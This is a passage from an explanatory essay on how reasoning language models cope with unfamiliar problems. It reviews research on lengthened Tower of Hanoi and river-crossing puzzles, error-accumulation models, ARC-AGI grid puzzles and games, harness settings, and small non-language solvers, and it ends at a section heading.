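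Nezhurina et al. designed the colleagues problem after o1-preview's release because the model had solved the cousins problem almost perfectly. On the new problem, it was right less than 80% of the time overall, and changing a single number moved its accuracy from below 60% to above 80%. It still did far better than the standard models, so contamination is unlikely to explain its whole lead, but it was less robust than its near-perfect score on the cousins problem had suggested.

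Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought and found that it consistently worked out which puzzle lay behind the random strings for four of the eight kinds of planning problem, including Blocksworld, and never for the other four. With the random strings, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others. If its success depended on recognition, it should have lost much more on the kinds it didn't recognise. It could have recognised a puzzle without writing this down, and its training may have included other disguised planning problems. Even so, it solved newly written problems in a vocabulary of random strings, which GPT-4.1 could not do at all.

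## Known puzzles made longer

Another way to make a familiar problem unusual is to keep its wording and rules but require a longer solution. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, did this with four classic puzzles. It drew wide attention for its finding that reasoning models fail completely when the puzzles exceed a certain size. Critics soon found faults in the study's design, but some of the failure remained after other researchers corrected those faults.

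### Four puzzles at increasing sizes

The team turned to puzzles because exam results were hard to interpret. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better on the 2025 exam, which suggests that the 2024 problems were in the training data. The team could make puzzles gradually larger and check every move with a simulator.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
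| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *N* discs to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry *N* actors and their *N* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
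| Blocksworld | Rearrange two stacks of blocks into one interleaved stack | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 to the standard model DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

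Deliberation let models solve longer versions of a puzzle, but only up to a certain size. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models were about as accurate as the reasoning models, sometimes more accurate, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. On the largest, both kinds scored close to zero, even when the standard models got enough extra attempts to use as many tokens in total as the reasoning models.

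The amount of thinking grew with puzzle size at first, then unexpectedly fell near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although the models were mostly far below their token limits. The decline was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this decline as a sign of a basic limit on how far this kind of reasoning can scale.

They also checked the candidate solutions in Claude's chains of thought. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually found a correct solution late, after several wrong attempts. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solutions.

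In one test, the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, but accuracy on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping still collapsed at about the same sizes. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a method, not only finding one. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence because its algorithm was a trial-and-error search through the legal moves, which left most of the work to the model.

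### Did the models run out of room?

To move *N* discs, a player moves the top *N* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the other *N* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

$$M(N) = 2M(N-1) + 1 = 2^N - 1$$

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens to write, which gives these lengths for the answer alone:

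| Discs | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model could write out the solution for 13 discs within the limit of 64,000 tokens, and the solution for 15 is about five times the limit. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the results for more than 12 discs. But the limit can't explain the collapse, which came at around eight or nine discs, as Lawsen acknowledged. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off.

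Lawsen's revised argument was that models stop early because they treat the answer as too long to write. In one replication Lawsen cites, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop writing "to avoid making this too long".

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave six reasoning models Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 discs and used other models to find chains of thought in which the model called the answer too long to write. The last column below shows the share of each model's failures, across all puzzle sizes, that the team attributed to stopping early for this reason. The accuracy figures are approximate, since some don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of the 30 problems at each size.

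| Model | 7 discs | 8 discs | 10 discs | Failures from stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 41% | 8% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 29% | 5% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 66% | 34% | 7% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 83% | 61% | 22% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 55% | 16% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 22% | 3% | 5% |

The two models that stopped early most often were the main reasoning models in the Apple study. Stopping early probably explains part of the fall in thinking tokens, since a model that abandons the move list also stops working through the moves. But Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest accuracy even though it hardly ever stopped early. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, stopped early far less often than its predecessor but still failed about five out of six times with 10 discs.

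Igbinedion and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful chains of thought that contained no such remarks. In a test with seven discs, the share of chains with these remarks fell from 63% to 34%, but the model solved only two puzzles in 30, up from one. Most of the attempts that no longer stopped early must have failed for another reason.

### One wrong move in a long list

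The simulator counted a solution as wrong if it contained a single illegal move, so even a small error rate per move greatly reduces accuracy on long solutions. If errors are independent, adding one disc roughly squares the accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight discs, which corresponds to getting 99.3% of moves right. At the same rate, it would solve 43% with seven discs, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten, so its accuracy would appear to collapse even though it was equally reliable on every move.

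Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first error usually came early, at around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for 10 discs. This is good evidence that the output limit didn't cause the errors, but a constant error rate could still explain them. A model that gets 0.7% of moves wrong has an even chance of making its first error within about 100 moves, whatever the number of discs.

Another of their observations is harder to explain this way. Claude got more than 100 moves right with 10 discs but made its first error before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 discs begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle for 10, because the player first has to move the top 10 discs to the same peg. So Claude failed on moves it got right in the smaller puzzle. A model that applied one procedure with a fixed error rate shouldn't do this regularly.

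Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested whether such failures could come from noise. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first *c* moves of a 10-disc puzzle, with the discs' labels shuffled so that a memorised answer would be wrong. The prompt explained that the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counting from the right, gives the disc to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100, so it moves the third-smallest disc. Even with this rule, accuracy collapsed as *c* grew.

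Their explanation is that a model's attention to earlier tokens is slightly inaccurate, and that these inaccuracies add up until the model picks a wrong token. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which an error can go. With two directions, it simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

If *r* is 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. The full formula fitted the Hanoi results and most of the other tasks tested, such as reversing lists and multiplying numbers. A good fit doesn't prove the mechanism is right, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. But the formula does show that accuracy can drop suddenly without any sudden change in how a model works.

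This also weakens the conclusion of Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle, and again found that accuracy dropped abruptly beyond a certain size. They argue that genuine step-by-step reasoning would decline gradually, so an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. But they also note that a constant error rate per move would alone produce a sharp collapse in Tower of Hanoi.

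### Solving the puzzle in pieces

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) split the Tower of Hanoi into short stages, asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to have trouble at four discs and often moved discs back and forth, legally but without making progress. Shortening the answers was therefore not enough to prevent failure, although starting a stage mid-puzzle also requires the model to work out what should come next.

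Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, removed that difficulty by supplying the best strategy and asking for one move per request. With up to 12 discs, o4-mini at low reasoning effort had an error rate of at most 8% on any step. That rate would still ruin a solution of 4,095 moves, but if the errors are independent, a majority vote among 11 answers reduces it to below 0.01%. Pushkin and Abbé say this explains why Meyerson and colleagues could solve large Hanoi puzzles by voting on each move.

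Voting was less reliable in Checker Jumping, where models made few errors on most moves but got certain positions wrong more than half the time. More votes only confirm such an error. These are the results for GPT-5.2, also at low effort:

| Checkers of each colour | Moves needed | Solved with voting | Solved with voting and looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
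| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

In the last column, when votes on a move disagreed, the model wrote out the next eight moves from several nearby positions, and the software combined the predictions. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, so looking ahead gives the model a chance to correct it. Without looking ahead, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 16 checkers of each colour but never solved the shorter one with 15, so something other than length caused it to fail with 15.

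### Answers written as programs

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models clearly had access to a correct general method, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, because the Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise.

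According to The Decoder, the comment began as a joke and was mostly written by Claude Opus. But its main points are easy to check, and others argued seriously for letting models use programs. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan asked why anyone should judge a language model on its own when ordinary chatbots can already run code. Shojaee's team at Apple answered that a mathematics teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. Chan is asking what an AI system can get done, while Shojaee's team is asking what the model can do through its chain of thought.

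Programs help with Hanoi because a few lines of code can generate thousands of moves, but many long tasks have no such shortcut. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol finished 32 of 77 long command-line tasks.

### Length or difficulty?

The River Crossing results are the clearest evidence that a longer puzzle is not always harder. The original study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and counted every answer to them as a failure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three.

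The larger puzzle is easy because one pattern solves it. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over, after 197 crossings. Each actor stays with their agent throughout. With five pairs and a boat for three, there are few valid solutions, and the model has to search for one.

Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the impossible versions and pointed out that their models mostly failed with three or more pairs. Three pairs need only 11 crossings, so neither length nor impossibility can explain the failures at that size. They suggest that the models had seen few River Crossing solutions in training. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, so not all reasoning models fail at this size.

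In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), the psychologist Gary Marcus saw the Apple results as proof that reasoning models still can't reason reliably beyond their training distribution. The Hanoi results don't prove this. The puzzle's rules and method are familiar and only the length is unusual, so the test mainly measures whether a model keeps going and makes almost no mistakes. A failure shows that the model can't be trusted to carry out a long procedure unaided, which matters in practice, but it is weak evidence that the model has no general method.

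Shorter puzzles can help show whether a model fails on longer ones because errors accumulate or because it learned a procedure tied to one length. The small models trained on four-letter strings also failed on three-letter strings, which accumulated errors can't explain. They had learned a procedure tied to four letters. The reasoning models in the Hanoi tests were nearly always right on small puzzles and failed only as the number of moves grew, as a mostly sound but imprecise method would.

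## Puzzles with new rules: the ARC-AGI tests

In the Tower of Hanoi tests, only the length was unfamiliar. ARC-AGI puzzles are short, but each has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. If deliberation helps with new rules, it should help on these puzzles.

François Chollet published the first set of puzzles in 2019 and proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Skill at one task is weak evidence of general ability, because a developer can make a system good at almost any one task by supplying enough data and practice. ARC Prize, a foundation he started with Mike Knoop in 2024, now maintains the tests and runs a yearly competition.

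### Learning a rule from examples

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must apply the same rule to a new grid, with two attempts and no credit unless every cell is right. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle in which two pairs show cyan diamonds drawn symmetrically around red lines, and the solver has to draw the diamonds for a new set of lines.

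Here is an invented puzzle of the same kind but simpler, on a black grid with four rows:

| | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | A red cell in row 1 | Red in rows 1 to 4 of that column |
| Example 2 | A green cell in row 2 | Green in rows 2 to 4 of that column |
| Example 3 | A blue cell in row 1, and a grey cell below it in row 3 | Blue in rows 1 and 2, grey in row 3, black in row 4 |
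| Test | One column has yellow in row 1 and grey in row 4. Another has red in row 2 and grey in row 3. | ? |

The first example could mean that a coloured cell fills its whole column, or that it draws a line downwards. The second example rules out filling the column, because the cell above the green one stays black. The third shows that a grey cell stops the line and doesn't draw one of its own. So in the test grid, yellow fills rows 1 to 3 and stops at the grey cell. The red cell draws no line because there is a grey cell directly beneath it.

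Chollet limited the puzzles to ideas that children learn by about the age of four, such as objects, counting and basic geometry. Each rule is new but built from familiar parts, so an ARC puzzle is partly a test of new rules and partly a test of combining known skills. Unlike in the vowel puzzle, the solver isn't told the rule.

ARC Prize divides the puzzles into three groups. Anyone can download the public ones with their answers, so models may have trained on them. ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private puzzles, but it sends them to companies' servers when it tests commercial models, which creates some risk of a leak. It uses the private puzzles to score its competition, where entries run without internet access. A high score on the public puzzles is therefore weaker evidence that a system can handle something new than a high score on either of the other two groups.

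At least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, but the average tester solved 60% of them, according to Vahdati and colleagues.

### From GPT-4o to o3

Standard models had almost no success with the first version, ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although the winner of a 2020 competition had reached about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o1-preview, the first reasoning model, beat GPT-4o but only matched Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model, and took about ten times as long.

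Later models improved quickly. ARC Prize reported these scores on the semi-private puzzles:

| Model | Score | Average tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 |
| o1, low effort | 20.5% | 7,000 |
| o1, medium effort | 31% | 13,000 |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 22,000 |
| o3-preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | 335,000 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | 57 million |

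The three rows for o1 are the best evidence here that deliberation itself helps, because the model and its training are the same in all three. Roughly tripling the tokens raised its score by 14.5 percentage points. The two rows for o3-preview, the version OpenAI showed in December 2024, also come from one model. The larger run used 172 times as much computation and about halved the error rate. Using later prices, ARC Prize estimated that the smaller run cost $26 per puzzle and the larger run $4,560, compared with about $5 to pay a person.

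The jump from o1 to o3-preview is much harder to interpret. Chollet credited it to a search over chains of thought, but OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the 400 puzzles in the public training set. The competition's rules allow this, since the training set exists to teach the format and the basic ideas. OpenAI described the puzzles as a tiny fraction of the training data, but ARC Prize had no version of the model without them to test, so it couldn't measure how much they had contributed.

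The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it solved 41% of the semi-private puzzles at low effort and 53% at medium effort, though at medium effort it returned no answer for seven of the 100. OpenAI said it hadn't trained this version directly on the puzzles. But the released o3 was also a different model, had less computation available for each answer and had extra training for use as a chatbot. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of training on the puzzles. Even so, 53% was about ten times GPT-4o's score, and direct training on the puzzles can't account for that.

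The released o3 also shows why the length of a chain of thought is a poor guide to its value. At high effort, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this run off its leaderboard because the unanswered puzzles tended to be harder. Among the answers o3 returned, the faster ones were more often correct. Within one run, a long chain often indicates a hard puzzle, even though raising the effort setting for the whole test improves the score. Some of the extra length is also wasted. On one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

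### ARC-AGI-2 and the familiar format

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids and the examples but made the rules more complicated, so that a solver may have to apply several in sequence or decide from the context which one applies. A typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The released o3, which had solved half of ARC-AGI-1, solved less than 3% of ARC-AGI-2. That gap closed within two years:

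| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 2.9% |
| November 2025 | Competition winner | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software from the company Poetiq | 54% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| December 2026 | Competition winner | 91.25% |

Vahdati and colleagues reported that systems of every type scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and they took this as a sign of a basic limit on combining rules. But their own figures include an exception, Gemini 3 Deep Think, which fell only from 96% to 84.6%. Results from the 2026 competition weaken the argument further. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

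Competition entries are weaker evidence about o1-style deliberation than the scores of commercial models, because teams build them specifically for these puzzles. The 2025 winner, for instance, trained a small model on large numbers of artificial puzzles and then trained it further on the examples in each test puzzle. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 entry that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open model write and test programs that transform the grids, and another component inspects and revises the results. Frieder concludes that no single part of the system explains its score.

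Testing a program matters because each puzzle comes with solved examples, and a program that doesn't reproduce their outputs must be wrong. Commercial models also benefit from this kind of checking. Poetiq's software has Gemini 3 Pro propose a solution, check it and try again, which raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Most new problems outside a test don't come with solved examples to check against.

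ARC Prize also suspects that the puzzles have become less unusual for the models. Models receive the grids as numbers, and the prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet ARC Prize (2025) found that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its chain of thought, matching the colours that ARC uses for those numbers. The model must have learned this colour code in training.

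The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how training could go much further than learning the colours. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful chains of thought and repeat. Millions of these puzzles might cover the range of possible rules so densely that a hidden test puzzle would closely resemble one the model had practised. Keeping the test puzzles secret wouldn't prevent this, because they are similar in kind to the public ones.

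ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose, but doesn't know how much it has helped. The colour code shows only that the model knew the format, and a model can know the format without being good at the puzzles. Some evidence also suggests that familiarity isn't enough. According to the same paper, the newest models still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 when they answered without extended reasoning, although they had presumably seen as much ARC material as the reasoning models. The paper gives no scores for this comparison.

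### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small video games (25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The system prompt includes the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and instructions on how to reply, but nothing about the rules or what counts as winning.

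A player might press one key and see a square slide left, press another and see nothing change, and then discover that touching a certain shape ends the level. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. ARC Prize checked that random play would rarely succeed, and kept a game only if at least two of ten people who tried it finished every level.

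The score measures how few actions a model needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. If a fairly efficient person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, then

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that uses fewer actions than the person gets extra credit, up to a small cap. If the person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%. ARC Prize stops a model that uses five times as many actions as the typical person, so the lowest score for a finished level is about 4%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first.

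This makes the percentages easy to misread. A model that finishes the first three of five levels as efficiently as the person, then gets stuck, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A model that finishes all five with twice as many actions scores 25%. A low score can therefore come from using too many actions as well as from failing to understand the game. A model can also write any number of tokens between actions without lowering its score, which favours thinking an idea through over trying it out.

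At launch, that advantage helped little. All the models tested were reasoning models, but the best score on the semi-private games was 0.51%, and GPT-5.4 at high effort scored 0.20%. Scores this low mean the models rarely got past the first level or two. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% by July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, about four times the previous record, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

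### Keeping reasoning between moves

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize used a plain one so that scores would reflect the models and not the skill of the harness's builders. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly with the plain harness, because the same model had finished the much longer video game Pokémon FireRed.

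OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to two features of the harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's hidden reasoning. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, so the model lost the record of what it had tried earlier.

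OpenAI changed the setup so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and old material was summarised, a method called compaction, instead of deleted. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score while reasoning far less. This suggests that a chain of thought is much more useful when the model can still consult it on the next move. With the first harness, the model had to redo the same reasoning repeatedly. The result isn't good evidence that memory matters more than reasoning, because the model retained its own earlier reasoning.

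The result also casts doubt on an earlier study by ARC Prize, which examined 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed their scores of under 1% to faults in reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In some cases the models may have been forgetting rather than reasoning badly, although OpenAI did not report rerunning GPT-5.5 with the new settings.

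Chollet accepted that such settings are fair if they are general features available to every customer. He acknowledged that different companies' models would then play under different conditions, according to The Decoder, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now reports two scores. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games, with the cost of the whole test:

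| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

On the standard harness, raising the effort from medium to maximum added 24 percentage points to Astra's score. It also nearly halved the cost, because Astra finished games in fewer moves and so needed fewer calls to the model. With the adapter, effort made almost no difference, partly because scores were already close to the maximum. But medium effort with the adapter beat maximum effort without it by 36 points, which suggests that much of the extra thinking on the standard harness went into recovering what the model had worked out on earlier moves.

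Astra does a good deal of thinking even at medium effort, so the table doesn't show how it would perform without deliberation. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This figure presumably comes from the runs with the adapter, since a model that efficient would score far above 62.7%.

The gap between the two harnesses was just as large in December 2026, when Faisal reported these results:

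| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

Claude Fable 5.2's lead on the standard harness could mean that it reasons better about new games or that it writes more useful notes to itself. The harness measures these two skills together.

### Software that supplies a method

The provider adapter only preserves what a model has thought. Other harnesses tell the model how to approach the game, and these can have an even larger effect. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema that asks a model to behave like a physicist. The model decides which shapes on the screen are objects, writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far and plans its moves by running it. The underlying model is unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol has now played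 the 25 public games in three ways:

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept between moves, with compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The last figure slightly overstates the model's performance, because Zeng and colleagues replayed any game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. A more serious problem is that the games are public, so anyone building a harness can study them and unintentionally choose methods that suit them. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game just by replaying human moves. ARC Prize refuses to put scores from public games on its official leaderboard.

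An earlier experiment shows how narrow such help can be. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the others. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from a Duke University team. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The first result shows that the model could read the screen and control the game but lacked a suitable strategy. The second shows that a strategy suited to one new game may be useless in another.

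When people supply the strategy, they deserve some of the credit for the score, but this objection is weaker for newer models. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra, with no special instructions, turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. This is close to the method that Schema had to impose on GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. OpenAI hasn't explained whether Astra learned to do this from reinforcement learning on other tasks or from examples of people's harnesses in use.

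Models can also store memory in ordinary files instead of hidden reasoning. In Frieder's system for the games, the model uses such files to list the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model running on a single graphics card. The winner of the private competition, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

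### Practice on similar games

The best score on the standard harness rose from 0.51% to 81.2% in about nine months, fast enough to make one suspect that developers trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize anticipated this and deliberately gave the private games mechanics that the public games don't contain. It also compared games with one another, and considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and still be less than half as long as two separate programs.

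These precautions limit what a model can gain from the public games, but they don't stop a company from producing thousands of similar games, and outsiders can't check whether one has. Practice on such games could explain part of the improvement from one model to the next, such as the rise from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra's training was the same whether it scored 38.6% at medium effort, 62.7% at maximum effort, or close to 100% when it kept its reasoning, so practice can't explain those differences.

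In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (January 2026) argued that AI reasoning remains "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", whereas human reasoning is not. On this view, a reasoning model does well only where its training covered the subject and it can check its answers. Astra's results count against a strict version of this claim, since the games avoid outside knowledge and the model had to work out what winning meant. The results are still consistent with a weaker version, because one studio made all the games under one set of design rules, and a game confirms success by moving the player to the next level, a signal that many unusual problems lack.

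### Solvers that write no chain of thought

Some systems that do well on the grid puzzles don't use language. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a commercial language model. It keeps a draft of the answer grid and a set of numbers that serves as working memory. It updates the working memory several times, uses it to revise the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

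CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters and no prior training. For each puzzle, it starts from random numbers and searches for about 20 minutes for the shortest description that reproduces that puzzle's grids. A short description has to use what the examples have in common, so it tends to capture the rule and fill in the missing grid correctly. The method solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half. It scored 44% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

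o1 at high effort had scored 35% on ARC-AGI-1. The sets of puzzles differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they are close enough to show that a system can solve many of these puzzles without writing down a single thought. Even a neural network is optional. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a purely symbolic program that searches for short rules and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time on each.

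This weakens any argument that a good ARC score is evidence of human-like deliberation. Deliberation can still help a language model, as o1's scores at different effort settings show. The small solvers also have advantages that o1 lacked. Their designers built them for coloured grids, and most of them train on the examples in the test puzzles before answering. They can't do anything else, while for o1 the puzzles were one task among thousands.

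Both the small solvers and reasoning models do a lot of computation on each new puzzle, and they usually correct a first attempt repeatedly. The Tiny Recursive Model revises a grid, CompressARC revises its own parameters, and o1 revises text. The ARC results are therefore stronger evidence for the value of test-time compute than for the value of reasoning in words.

Language models have taken the lead over other systems as the puzzles have become harder, though not in every case. In 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, far below the winning entries but far above the released o3. In 2025, the best competition entry on an early version of the games was a small image-processing network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen and tried those first. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by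 exploring until it happened to find a way to win.

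## Changing how long one model thinks

o1's scores on the ARC puzzles rose with its effort setting. Comparing a model with itself in this way is the cleanest test of deliberation, because only the thinking changes, not the model or its training.

The main flaw in comparing one model with thinking on and off is that the gap may overstate how much thinking helps. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for answers that came after a long chain of thought, so it has had little practice at answering directly. With thinking off, it may therefore do worse than a standard model would.

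Other problems push the result the opposite way. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that, even with thinking off, models with a thinking switch gave longer and more reflective answers than a model that had never had a thinking mode. Limits on thinking can also have little effect. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 could think for up to 32,000 tokens per request in one condition and 4,000 in another, but the median turn used only 420 tokens in the first and 387 in the second. Researchers therefore need to count the tokens a model actually writes.

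### Longer thinking and more attempts

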